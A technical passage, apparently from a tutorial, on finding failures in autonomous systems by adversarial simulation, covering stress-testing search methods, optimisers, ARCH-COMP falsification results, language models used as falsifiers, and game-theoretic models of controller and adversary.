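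Corso and colleagues describe a recurrent policy, published by Koren and Kochenderfer in 2019, that receives no observations during the run. Its inputs are the starting state and its own previous disturbance. These are enough when the simulator is deterministic, although the network has to learn to infer the current state from them.

### Carrying failures from a cheap simulator to a detailed one

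Learning a policy can take tens of thousands of simulation steps or more, which is a serious obstacle when a detailed simulator renders camera images and runs the car's complete software. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021), Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer do most of the searching in a crude simulator and then adapt the failure to the detailed one. They use the *backward algorithm*, which Salimans and Chen developed in 2018 to learn a difficult video game from a single demonstration.

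Here the demonstration is a failure from the crude simulator. The algorithm replays its disturbances in the detailed simulator to get a sequence of states. Training starts 10 steps before the end of this sequence, where the policy has little left to learn. Each time a batch of runs contains a failure, the starting point moves back 4 steps, until the policy can cause a failure from the beginning. The vehicle's values of $V$ were found in the same order, starting with the last error. Training involves some randomness, so the policy can depart from the demonstration and end with a different, more likely failure.

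Some demonstrations depend on a flaw in the crude simulator and have no counterpart in the detailed one. The algorithm therefore limits the training at each starting point and moves to an earlier one when it reaches the limit. After five such moves in a row without a failure, it rejects the demonstration as spurious. Rejecting a demonstration usually takes little computation because the early training runs are short.

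The tests used a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian crosses. The table gives the number of steps in the detailed simulator before the first failure and, in brackets, that number as a percentage of the direct search's.

| What the crude simulator simplified | Direct search | Backward algorithm, new policy | Backward algorithm, policy from crude simulator | Steps in crude simulator |
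|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 (44.1%) | 15,230 (34.0%) | 25,600 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 (28.5%) | 2,840 (6.1%) | 57,200 |
| No filter to smooth noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 (41.5%) | 2,750 (6.1%) | 112,000 |
| No lidar-based perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 (4.7%) | not possible | 100,000 |

The failures also had higher total rewards than those from the direct search in every case, so the faster search did not produce less likely failures. In the last case, the two simulators took disturbances of different lengths, and the old network did not fit the new problem.

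The method saves only detailed steps. With a new policy, the total number of steps in both simulators was higher than for the direct search in three of the four cases, so the method is worthwhile only if the crude steps take little computing time, as they often will in practice. Koren and colleagues finally connected the method to DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator, and found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds per step. At this rate, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days, though they did not run one in DriveSim. The car still used the simple controller from the other tests, so the result is better evidence of how long the search takes than of how well it finds faults in real driving software.

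The 6.1 per cent figures also need a caveat, because Koren and colleagues mention several other cases in which the policy from the crude simulator found no failure at all, while a new policy did. They suspect that the old policy had already narrowed its range of disturbances and explored too little. They advise trying the old policy first and starting afresh if it finds no failure. The table also gives one number per case with no measure of spread, so I wouldn't read much into a difference like that between 28.5 and 41.5 per cent.

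A larger risk is that the demonstration steers the search away from failures that only the detailed simulator contains. For example, the version of the vehicle with a plausibility check parks unless each reading is one lower than the last. If the crude simulator leaves out the check, the demonstration is (0, 1, 2), but the only failure in the detailed simulator is (2, 2, 2). Training from the third step finds nothing because the check has already parked the vehicle. Training from the second step also finds nothing because the first reading was 3, and no second error can both pass the check and keep the vehicle moving. The algorithm finds the failure only when the starting point moves back to the first step, where the policy can change the first error. With a stricter limit on unsuccessful moves, it would have rejected the demonstration as spurious one step too early.

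## When the adversary sees only past outcomes

Testers often cannot access the simulator's state. The collision-avoidance software that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program with hidden memory. The state can also be unavailable when nobody is hiding it, because large simulators often consist of modules that each store their own memory. Lee and colleagues note that assembling one full state from these modules is inconvenient and can break the modular design. In other cases the state is hidden deliberately, for the commercial reasons mentioned earlier or, as Corso and colleagues and Stanford AI Lab note, for privacy. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, add that testers who use someone else's simulator may be unable to read its internal state.

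In all these cases, the tester can still submit a disturbance trajectory, wait for the run to finish and look at the result.

### The adversary's history and strategy

Let $\mathbf{x}^{(i)}$ be the disturbance trajectory that the adversary tried in run $i$, and $y_i$ the outcome that the simulator returned. After $n$ runs, the adversary holds the history

$$h_n = \big((\mathbf{x}^{(1)}, y_1),\, \dots,\, (\mathbf{x}^{(n)}, y_n)\big).$$

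Its *strategy* $\sigma$ is a rule that turns any such history into the next trajectory to try:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(n+1)} = \sigma(h_n)$$

The rule may include random draws. Before the first run the history is empty, so the first trajectory can depend only on what the tester knew beforehand, such as the disturbance model.

This adversary chooses all the errors for a run before the run begins, so it can learn only from earlier runs. If the vehicle with the faulty range sensor parks at the second step, the third error is wasted. If the starting state is known and nothing else is random, the adversary can still reach every failure that a closed-loop adversary could, but it may need many more runs.

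### Three levels of feedback

How many more runs depends on what $y_i$ contains. The table compares two runs of the vehicle, neither of which ends in a collision.

| What the simulator returns | Errors (0, 0, 0) | Errors (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | no failure | no failure |
| A cost for the whole run (closest gap) | 2 | 1 |
| Likelihood, failure flag and gap at each step | 0.9 at gap 3, 0.9 at gap 2, 0.9 at gap 2; no failure | 0.9 at gap 3, 0.09 at gap 2, 0.9 at gap 1; no failure |

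An adversary that sees only pass or fail cannot tell the two runs apart. If it sees the closest gap, it can tell that (0, 1, 0) came nearer to a collision. From the step-by-step record, it can also tell when the difference arose and how unlikely the error that caused it was.

Step-by-step likelihoods come from the environment, so obtaining them does not require a company to reveal its software. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that the tester may need to know the environment's probabilities while the system under test remains strictly a black box. An adversary that chooses the sensor errors directly can calculate their likelihood from the disturbance model.

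### Searching with pass or fail alone

Suppose $k$ of the $N$ possible trajectories fail, and nothing indicates which ones. The adversary tries them in random order without repeating any. The $k$ failing trajectories divide the $N - k$ safe ones into $k + 1$ groups: those before the first failure, those between one failure and the next, and those after the last. In a random order, all these groups have the same average size, $(N-k)/(k+1)$. The adversary has to get through the group before the first failure and then make one more run, so the average number of runs is

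$$\frac{N-k}{k+1} + 1 = \frac{N+1}{k+1}.$$

For the vehicle, $N = 27$ and $k = 6$, so the average is $28/7 = 4$ runs. Allowing repeats raises it only slightly, to $N/k = 4.5$.

Drawing the errors from the disturbance model instead would take 1,000 runs on average to find a failure, because the vehicle collides once in 1,000 runs in real operation. Choosing each of the 27 trajectories with equal probability finds a failure much sooner because it ignores how unlikely large errors are. But the adversary is then equally likely to report any of the six failures, so it reports the one most likely in real operation, (0, 1, 2), only one time in six.

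A tester who wants the most likely failure can run the trajectories in order from most to least likely. Ten of them are more likely than (0, 1, 2), and five others are exactly as likely. All fifteen are safe, so the first collision comes between the 11th and the 16th run and is certain to be the most likely one. This method needs only pass-or-fail feedback, but it is practical only when there are few trajectories.

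#### How the count grows with the horizon

With three possible errors at each of $T$ steps, $N = 3^T$. For a run of 50 steps, this is about $7 \times 10^{23}$. If exactly one of those trajectories fails, a random search needs about $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ runs on average. At a million runs per second, that would take 11 billion years.

Corso and colleagues call this exponential growth the biggest drawback of optimising over whole trajectories. But the difficulty depends on how many steps require something particular to happen, not on the length of the run. If the vehicle starts 50 cells from the obstacle and has 50 steps, only the last two errors matter. Two ninths of all trajectories still end in a collision, and a random search still needs about 4.5 runs. If a failure needs one specific error out of three at each of ten steps, a random search takes about $3^{10}$, or 59,000, runs, however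 many other steps the run contains.

### What a distance is worth

The simulator now returns the closest gap. The adversary starts with no errors and changes one error at a time, keeping any change that lowers its objective function.

| Run | Errors | Closest gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | starting point |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | discard |
| 3 | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | discard |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | keep |
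| 5 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | discard |
| 6 | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | collision |

This takes six runs, two more than random guessing needs on average. In the 50-step version, the adversary does much worse. It tries both possible changes to each of the first 48 errors before it reaches one that matters, and it finds the collision on the 100th run. Feedback helps little when failures are common among the trajectories.

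Using past outcomes to guide the search becomes valuable when failures are rare. For the failure that needs ten specific errors, if each correct error lowers the value of the cost function regardless of the others, one pass through a 50-step run finds the failure in at most 101 runs, compared with 59,000 for random search.

That supposition can easily be false. The version of the vehicle with a plausibility check parks unless each reading is one lower than the last, and its only failure is (2, 2, 2). When the search above starts from (0, 0, 0), all six single changes leave the closest gap at 2, so it stops without finding the failure.

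### Three kinds of optimiser

Corso and colleagues recommend optimisers that can escape from such dead ends. These optimisers have to rely on the costs of the runs they have tried, because the slope of the cost function isn't available for a black-box system.

#### Simulated annealing

*Simulated annealing* makes a random change to the current trajectory $\mathbf{x}$ to get a new one, $\mathbf{x}'$. It always accepts a change that lowers the cost, and it accepts any other change with probability

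$$\exp\big(-\beta\,(c(\mathbf{x}') - c(\mathbf{x}))\big).$$

The search therefore always accepts a change that leaves the cost the same. This is enough for it to make progress against the vehicle with the plausibility check. It can go from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0) at the same cost, then to (2, 2, 0), which has a closest gap of 1, and then to the collision at (2, 2, 2).

The search can also go from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), which has the same cost as (2, 2, 0) but is a trap. To get out, the search must pass through (2, 1, 0) or (1, 2, 0), where the vehicle parks a cell earlier and the cost rises from 1 to 2. It accepts that change with a probability of 37 per cent if $\beta = 1$ and 5 per cent if $\beta = 3$. (Corso and colleagues call $\beta$ a temperature, but in this formula a higher value makes the search stricter.) The usual practice is to start with a low $\beta$ and raise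 it gradually, because the search stays in the trap if $\beta$ rises too soon.

Real disturbances usually have limits, and random changes often break them. To avoid this, Abbas and others (2013) pick a random direction, calculate how far the trajectory can move that way without breaking a limit, and draw a step from that range. Aerts and others (2018) also let an outer search choose how many disturbances a run contains, because some systems fail only when disturbances alternate at a certain speed.

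Annealing keeps only one trajectory at a time and needs almost no calculation between runs. It suits problems where each simulation takes little compute and the cost function has many local minima.

#### Evolutionary search

*Evolutionary algorithms*, such as the genetic algorithm in *Dynasto*, recombine and mutate a population of trajectories, favouring those with low costs. Joining the first two errors of (0, 1, 0) to the last error of (0, 0, 2) gives (0, 1, 2), which makes the original vehicle collide although neither parent does.

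Joining the parents works well here because they contribute errors at different steps. It works less well when the effect of an error depends on what came before, as in the version with the plausibility check.

Evolutionary algorithms can handle mixtures of discrete and continuous disturbances, and even disturbances that aren't lists of numbers. Corso and Kochenderfer used one to evolve their short descriptions of failures. Corso and colleagues note that these algorithms aren't guaranteed to converge but have worked on very large input spaces, such as encounters between several aircraft.

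#### Bayesian optimisation

*Bayesian optimisation* does extra computation between runs so that it needs fewer of them. It fits a *surrogate model*, which predicts the cost of every untried trajectory, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, this time over possible cost functions. After each run, the optimiser updates the surrogate and uses it to choose the next trajectory.

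We can work through one such step for the original vehicle. So far the adversary has tried (0, 0, 0), with a closest gap of 2, and (0, 1, 0), with a closest gap of 1. Suppose the tester expected a closest gap of 2 for every trajectory before any runs, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the closest gaps of two trajectories have a correlation of 1/2 if the trajectories differ in one error, 1/4 if they differ in two and 1/8 if they differ in three.

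For the three candidates below, the Gaussian-process formulas depend only on the nearest run. If that run has cost $y$ and correlation $r$ with the candidate, the candidate's predicted cost is $2 + r(y - 2)$ and the variance is $1 - r^2$.

| Candidate | Nearest run | $r$ | Predicted cost | Standard deviation | Prediction minus 1 s.d. | Prediction minus 3 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | 1/2 | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.63 | −1.10 |
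| (2, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | 1/4 | 1.75 | 0.97 | 0.78 | −1.15 |
| (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 1.13 | −0.60 |

A common rule is to pick the candidate with the lowest value after subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation. Subtracting one standard deviation selects (0, 1, 2), which is close to the best run so far, while subtracting three selects (2, 1, 2), which is further from anything the adversary has tried.

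Both happen to be collisions, but the surrogate can't identify them as such. With one standard deviation, (0, 1, 2) ties with three safe trajectories, (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). If the optimiser breaks the tie at random, its next run has a 25 per cent chance of a collision. A random choice among the 25 untried trajectories would have a 24 per cent chance, so the surrogate needs more than two runs to be much help.

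This method suits simulations that are slow or return noisy objective values. Gaussian processes scale poorly with the number of runs and the number of dimensions, and a run of 50 steps with six disturbance values per step has 300 dimensions. Mathesen and others (2019) therefore use one surrogate for the whole space and separate ones for promising regions.

ARIsTEO, a tool for models that take hours per simulation, relies even more heavily on a surrogate. It searches for failures in a fast approximate model, then checks them on the real one (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). If a failure is spurious, the tool uses that run to improve the approximation and searches again.

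### Tree search when the only control is a seed

All three optimisers require an adversary that can choose the disturbances, but in the ACAS X search it could choose only random seeds. At each step, the simulator used the seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model, then returned the disturbance's likelihood, a failure flag and the miss distance.

Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so a search can't make a disturbance slightly larger by adding 1 to the seed. But a given seed always produces the same disturbance in a given state, so two runs that begin with the same ten seeds pass through the same states for ten steps. The search can therefore use the sequence of seeds in place of the hidden state, and can restore that state by replaying the sequence from the start.

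Lee and colleagues build a variant of *Monte Carlo tree search* on this idea. The method grows a tree of possible decisions and concentrates on branches that have scored well. Each node is a seed sequence $\bar{s}$. For each seed $\bar{x}$ tried at a node, the tree stores a count $N(\bar{s}, \bar{x})$ and an average total reward $Q(\bar{s}, \bar{x})$.

1. Start with an empty tree, and set the best total reward so far to minus infinity.
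2. Begin a run by resetting the simulator and emptying the current seed sequence.
3. If the current sequence isn't in the tree, add it as a new node. Finish the run with random seeds, add up the rewards and go to step 8.
4. If the sequence is in the tree, add 1 to its number of visits, $N(\bar{s})$. If the node has fewer than $kN(\bar{s})^{\alpha}$ seeds, draw a new one at random and add it. Here $k$ and $\alpha$ are settings of the search.
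5. Choose the seed at this node with the highest value of

$$Q(\bar{s}, \bar{x}) + c\,\sqrt{\ln N(\bar{s}) \,/\, N(\bar{s}, \bar{x})}.$$

6. Advance the simulator by one step with that seed, and compute the adaptive stress testing reward from the three values it returns.
7. If the run isn't over, add the seed to the current sequence and go back to step 3.
8. Go back through the nodes where the search chose a seed in step 5. At each one, increase the seed's count by 1 and update its average with the total reward from that point to the end of the run.
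9. If the whole run has a higher total reward than any before it, save its seed sequence. Start again from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the saved sequence.

Step 4 is necessary because there are so many seeds. If the search drew a new one on every visit, it would rarely return to a seed that had done well, and the tree would stay one level deep. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a node has 10 seeds after 100 visits. In step 5, the square-root term raises the scores of seeds that the search has rarely tried. A new seed has a count of 0, so a program must treat its score as infinite instead of dividing by zero. Step 9 saves the best run separately because the tree stores only averages and doesn't record the random seeds that finish a run.

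The simulator returns its three values during the run, but the adversary learns only between runs because the choice in step 5 uses only averages from earlier runs.

#### Scaling the miss distance

Until the search finds its first collision, it relies on the miss distance to measure progress. For the vehicle, the reward defined earlier penalises this progress. Moving from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) reduces the miss distance by 1 but lowers the log-likelihood by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The total reward falls, so the tree search learns to avoid the near miss.

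Multiplying the miss distance by any number above 2.3 corrects this. Miss distances between aircraft, measured in feet, are usually large enough without scaling. Koren and Kochenderfer multiply the final distance between car and pedestrian by 10,000, which is enough for it to influence their search.

#### Evaluating the system once per run

Moss and colleagues adapted the tree search to software that doesn't operate step by step. Their system under test, part of a commercial flight management system under development, predicts an aircraft's path from a complete flight plan with waypoints and winds. They treated each waypoint as one step but called the software only at the end of the plan, because every call took a lot of computation. The search passed the result back to all the steps that had led to it. It found more failures than random simulation did, and those failures were more likely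 to occur.

Moss and colleagues use a reward of $\log p - d$ at the end of a safe run and 100 times that amount after a failure. The factor is a bonus only if $\log p - d$ is positive. If it is negative, a failure scores 100 times worse than a safe run with the same values. They warn that the reward may not suit other problems, so anyone who copies it should check the sign first.

#### What replay requires, and how it breaks

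The method works only if the same seeds always give the same run and a reset restores the same initial state. If a module draws its own random numbers or depends on the computer's clock, one seed sequence leads to different states in different runs, and the tree averages rewards from unrelated situations. This produces no error message, and engineers may first notice the problem when they replay a saved failure and it ends safely.

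The earlier check of running the same input twice also works here, and the first step at which the returned values differ shows when the stray randomness took effect. An incomplete reset is harder to notice, because running the same sequence twice may leave the same residue in memory each time. A better test is to run sequence A, then a very different sequence B, then A again.

Seeds are also a poor permanent record of a failure. If a programmer adds one random draw to the simulator, the old seeds may produce different disturbances, and the failure can disappear even though no one has fixed it. If the simulator can log the disturbances themselves, they are worth saving along with the seeds.

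### A network that sees only its own disturbances

Koren and Kochenderfer replace the tree with a recurrent neural network. Its only inputs are the starting conditions and its own previous disturbance, and its internal memory takes the place of the seed sequence. Like the tree search, the network needs a deterministic simulator, but it chooses the disturbances directly.

Koren and Kochenderfer tested it on a car approaching a crosswalk, with runs of up to 50 steps. The starting conditions had five dimensions: the pedestrian's position (two numbers) and speed, and the car's position and speed. They split each dimension in half, which gave 32 regions, and ran three kinds of search separately from the centre of each region. They also trained a single recurrent network on starting conditions from the whole space.

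| Search | Regions with a collision (of 32) | Average score of collisions | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −192.92 | −145.80 |
| Network that sees the state | 29 | −229.80 | −139.38 |
| Recurrent network, one per region | 30 | −236.25 | −125.51 |
| Single recurrent network, at the centres | 25 | −148.48 | −98.85 |
| Single recurrent network, best run in each region | 32 | −133.86 | −91.67 |

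A higher score means the disturbances were closer to the average disturbance. The recurrent networks did about as well as the networks that saw the state. This fits the earlier argument that seeing the state does not let the adversary find additional failures in a deterministic simulator with a known initial state.

The averages are harder to compare because each covers only the regions where that search found a collision. Tree search may have a good average partly because it failed in the difficult regions. The network in the last row also had an advantage because it could try many starting points in each region. But the single network had higher average and best scores even at the centres, so sharing experience between similar starting conditions probably helps. However, it found collisions from fewer centres than the separate networks did, so a tester who cares about one particular starting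 point should still train a network for it.

(The paper gives the size of a training batch as 500,000 steps and also as 1,000 runs of at most 50 steps, which would be 50,000. The number of simulations behind these results is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten.)

### How many simulations current tools need

Developers compare falsification tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a competition for software that tests or verifies systems combining continuous motion with discrete switching. Each tool gets ten attempts at every requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes uniform random search as a baseline.

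The table covers four requirements for a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, where the adversary controls the throttle and brake. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations in those attempts.

| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 8 (472.6) | 0 | 10 (30.7) |
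| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 (7.6) | 10 (179.2) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (9.7) | 10 (20.7) |
| After shifting into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 3 (932.0) | 0 | 10 (40.4) | 6 (1,008.3) | 10 (23.3) |
| If engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (251.3) | 8 (280.0) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (544.6) | 10 (53.3) |

ATheNA uses simulated annealing, guided partly by hints that its developers wrote after studying the model. ForeSee combines a tree search over the parts of the requirement with an evolutionary optimiser. Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation, with a single budget of 1,500 simulations for all ten gearbox requirements. CRLFal is a closed-loop adversary that learns from the partial trajectory during a run.

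Random search beats the outcome-only tools on the engine-speed requirement, where failures are evidently common. Failures of the car's speed requirement are rare. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) show that there is little room to violate it. With full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2. Random throttle settings almost never come that close to full power.

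The means understate the differences because they leave out unsuccessful attempts. Judging by the means, random search needs 23 times as many simulations as ForeSee on the fourth-gear requirement. If each of its seven unsuccessful attempts used all 1,500 simulations, random search ran about 4,430 for each failure it found, or 110 times as many as ForeSee.

CRLFal's results suggest that an adversary benefits from watching the run. The comparison is imperfect, though, because CRLFal used a more restricted set of throttle and brake signals than the other tools in the table, and some failures may be easier to find within that set. The teams also ran their tools on their own machines and with different versions of the simulation software.

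The organisers rerun the submitted inputs to check them, but rounding can make a valid input fail. One model requires a throttle angle below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO had found failures just under this limit, but the results file rounded the angle to exactly 61.2, so the checking program rejected the inputs as invalid.

According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the tools in the 2024 competition succeeded about equally often but differed considerably in how many simulations they needed. One tool, FReaK, needed very few, but it didn't take part in 2026.

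#### Language models as the adversary

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model as the strategy $\sigma$. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, prompts the model with the requirement and all earlier inputs and robustness values, and the model generates one new input. The tool needed fewer simulations on average than existing falsification tools on 14 of 21 ARCH-COMP requirements. On six of them, it typically found a failure in the first simulation.

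A numerical optimiser has no information before its first run, so it could find a violation on that run only by luck. The language model starts with the signal names, and someone who reads "speed must stay below 120" next to an input called "throttle" will probably try full throttle. After each run it also receives the output signals and the moment that determined the robustness, so it sees more than outcomes. GLLMPro, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 and first entered the competition in 2026, is closer to the outcome-only case. Its prompts contain the requirement, a description of the system's inputs and outputs, and the robustness of earlier tests.

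Some of this success could come from memory. The ARCH-COMP models have been public for years, and the 2025 report prints ATheNA's hints, one of which recommends keeping the throttle high to violate the speed requirement. A language model may have seen this material during training. It would have no such memory of a company's unpublished system, whose signals may also have names that mean nothing to an outsider. The 2025 competition introduced five artificial models whose outputs have names like $b_1$, so results on those should better indicate how a language model would perform with uninformative names.

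## When the test is a search and when it is a game between two players

*Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) treats each time step as a round in which the controller picks an action to keep the state safe, and the environment, as the adversary, then picks a disturbance to make it unsafe. When the controller's rule is fixed, as it was in every search so far, only the adversary has choices to make, and Yang and Ozay call this a one-player game.

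That side needs a *best response*, the strategy that does best against the opponent's known strategy. For example, if the adversary's goal is the most likely collision, the errors (0, 1, 2) are the best response to a vehicle that advances on readings of at least 3.

A tester with a formula for the whole simulation can solve the one-player game backwards, as in the earlier calculation of $V$, but keeping track only of which states can lead to a failure. Let $B_0$ be the set of failures, and let $f$ be one step of the whole simulation, as before. Then

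$$B_{k+1} = \{\, s : \text{some } x \text{ gives } f(s, x) \in B_k \,\}.$$

For the vehicle, $B_1$ contains a gap of 1, $B_2$ a gap of 2 and $B_3$ a gap of 3, which is where the run starts. Each step needs the controller's decision in every state, which is hard to work out for a neural network. Yang and Ozay avoid this by first solving a game in which the controller is unknown.

### Starting points from which no controller is safe

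In this *dual game*, the tester plays the environment and has to force a failure whatever the controller does. Let $g(s, a, x)$ be the next state if the system takes action $a$, and let $D_0$ again be the set of failures. Then

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a, \text{ some } x \text{ gives } g(s, a, x) \in D_k \,\}.$$

The union of all these sets, $D$, is precisely the set of states from which no controller, even one that knows the exact state, can stay safe if the environment plays well.

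For the vehicle, $D$ contains only the collision itself, because a controller that parks immediately never hits anything. If the obstacle can also roll one cell towards the vehicle, once per run, then a gap of 1 with the roll still available is in $D$ too, because the vehicle cannot reverse. A gap of 2 is not in $D$, because a parked vehicle would still have one cell left after the roll.

Yang and Ozay call failures that start inside $D$ *generic* and those that start outside it *controller-specific*. This distinction defines precisely when a collision is unavoidable, as with an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment, without assigning blame. However, the tester needs a mathematical model of everything except the controller, so the method suits gray-box systems.

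The edge of $D$ is a good place to start a test. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) draws starting points from the boundary of a set of states that some controller can keep safe. A controller slightly worse than the best one is likely to fail there. If it does, the same set can be used to supervise the controller in operation and keep the system safe.

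### Finding the failures of one controller

Yang and Ozay start their tests outside $D$, so a failure requires sensor errors that cause the controller to move the system into $D$. With the rolling obstacle, an error of 1 at a gap of 2 makes the vehicle read 3 and advance to a gap of 1, and the obstacle's roll then causes the failure. The original vehicle needed a further error of 2 to fail.

The method finds misleading readings without analysing the controller by looking for a reading on which every action could be wrong. In a toy example, the controller can choose "blue" or "red". Only blue is safe in state 3 and only red is safe in state 4, but the sensor can report 3 in both. The tester gives the controller a reading of 3. If the controller picks blue, the tester puts the system in state 4, and if it picks red, in state 3. The method repeats this step backwards until it reaches an allowed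 starting state.

The vehicle has no such reading, because parking is never wrong. Yang and Ozay's remedy is to consider only some of the actions at a time. Advancing is wrong at a gap of 1, where the sensor can report 1, 2 or 3. Three queries reveal that the controller parks on 1 and 2 but advances on 3. A reading of 3 is also possible at gaps of 2 and 3, so three readings of 3 in a row take the vehicle from the start to a collision. They correspond to the errors (0, 1, 2). (The method requires a controller that decides from the latest reading alone, so being parked has to count as part of the vehicle's state and not as the controller's memory.)

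In one test, two identical cars approach a crossing at the same speed and from the same distance. Each car estimates its own position to within 0.25 metres and the other's to within 1 metre, and the car that would get there sooner has priority. In dozens of simulations with random errors, the cars never collided. The method found errors that make each car calculate that it has priority, so both accelerate into the crossing.

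Yang and Ozay also generated 18 random problems. The method produced a failing run for each, although only 11 of these runs began in the required starting region. Yang and Ozay then simulated ten runs from each failing run's starting point with random disturbances, and in 15 of the 18 problems none of the ten failed. Failure is therefore not the usual outcome from those 15 starting points, though ten runs are too few to show that it is rare.

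Yang and Ozay tried S-TaLiRo, the falsification tool from 2011, on eight cases, and it found a failure in only one. They call the comparison with their own method unfair, because S-TaLiRo had to treat the whole simulation as a black box while their method had a model of the physics. Their method can also miss failures.

### Choosing the rule as well as the disturbances

The problem changes if the designer can still alter the vehicle's rule. Suppose the vehicle advances only on readings of at least 4. At a gap of 1 the largest possible reading is 3, so no allowed error can cause a collision. But at the starting gap of 3, the vehicle can move only if an error raises the reading.

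| Result of the run | Advance on at least 3 | Advance on at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parks at gap 3 | 0 | 90% |
| Parks at gap 2 | 90% | 9.9% |
| Parks at gap 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Collides | 0.1% | 0 |

The stricter rule moves every outcome back by one cell. A tester searching for collisions works within one column at a time, and finds (0, 1, 2) in the first column and nothing in the second. Because the search looks only for collisions, it doesn't reveal any problem with a vehicle that usually stays still.

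The first rule advances 1.101 cells on average, one more than the second rule's 0.101, but it causes one collision per 1,000 runs. It is therefore better on average only if a collision is less bad than losing 1,000 cells of progress.

A tester can require progress by setting a deadline. If the vehicle must get within two cells of the obstacle in three steps, the stricter rule fails in 90 per cent of runs. Yang and Ozay tested a controller with both safety and progress requirements. Sensor errors made it keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right until it was too close to do either. It then braked safely but missed its deadline.

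### The two-player game written out

When both sides have a choice and neither sees everything, the usual model is a *partially observable stochastic game*. *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2020) uses it to design controllers that must withstand an attacker. The game's parts, in the notation used so far, are as follows.

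- The players are the system and the adversary.
- There is a set of states $s$, including an initial state $s_1$.
- The system chooses an action $a$ and the adversary a disturbance $x$ at each step.
- A transition function $P(s' \mid s, a, x)$ gives the probability of each next state.
- Two observation functions, $O^{\text{sys}}(o \mid s)$ and $O^{\text{adv}}(o \mid s)$, give the probability of what each player observes.
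- The payoff to the system is the probability that the run satisfies the safety property $\psi$. The adversary tries to make it as small as possible.

A strategy gives a player's next choice from its observations so far. If $\kappa$ is the system's strategy and $\pi$ the adversary's, the design problem is

$$\max_{\kappa}\; \min_{\pi}\; \Pr(\mathbf{s} \in \psi \mid \kappa, \pi).$$

Validation fixes $\kappa$, so the maximum disappears and only the adversary's own decision process remains.

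For the vehicle, $a$ is to advance or park and $x$ is the sensor error. The system observes the unused sensor reading, and the state must include that reading because observations in this model depend only on the state. A controller that always parks earns the highest possible payoff, so a useful design problem must also require or reward progress.

In this version the players act simultaneously. In *Partially Observable Games for Secure Autonomy*, Ahmadi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2020) let them take turns, which fits the vehicle better because the controller acts after the error has affected the reading. They point out that finding optimal strategies for such games is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. This applies to games without a time limit, whereas the vehicle's three-step game has so few possibilities that a program could check them all.

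Both groups therefore restrict each player to a finite memory. Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues (2019) also assume, in *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints*, that the designer knows how much memory the adversary has. They consider this reasonable, but a controller designed this way may not withstand an adversary with more memory.

### Who commits first

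In the formula above, the system commits to a strategy before the adversary responds. Ramasubramanian and colleagues use this order, which makes the contest a *Stackelberg* game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before choosing a response. Validation has the same order, since the designer delivers a finished rule and the tester then searches for its weaknesses.

Reversing the order can change the result. Suppose the vehicle's sensor now has a constant offset of either 0 or 2 and no other errors. The table gives the number of cells the vehicle advances under each rule.

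| Rule | Offset 0 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance on at least 3 | 1 | collision |
| Advance on at least 4 | 0 | 2 |

A collision counts as −10. If the designer commits first, the better rule is to advance on at least 4. The adversary responds with an offset of 0, and the vehicle stays where it is. If the adversary commits first and the designer sees the offset, the designer can pick the better rule for that offset. The adversary's best choice is still 0, but now the vehicle advances one cell. The designer gains that cell by knowing the offset, which in practice means calibrating the sensor before setting the rule.

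The order of moves within each time step also matters. In one example, a car can swerve left or right around a pedestrian, who can also step left or right. The pedestrian can always end up in front of the car by moving second, but if the pedestrian moves first, the car can always react and avoid them. The dual game lets the environment move second, so $D$ is larger than it would be if the controller could react to each disturbance.

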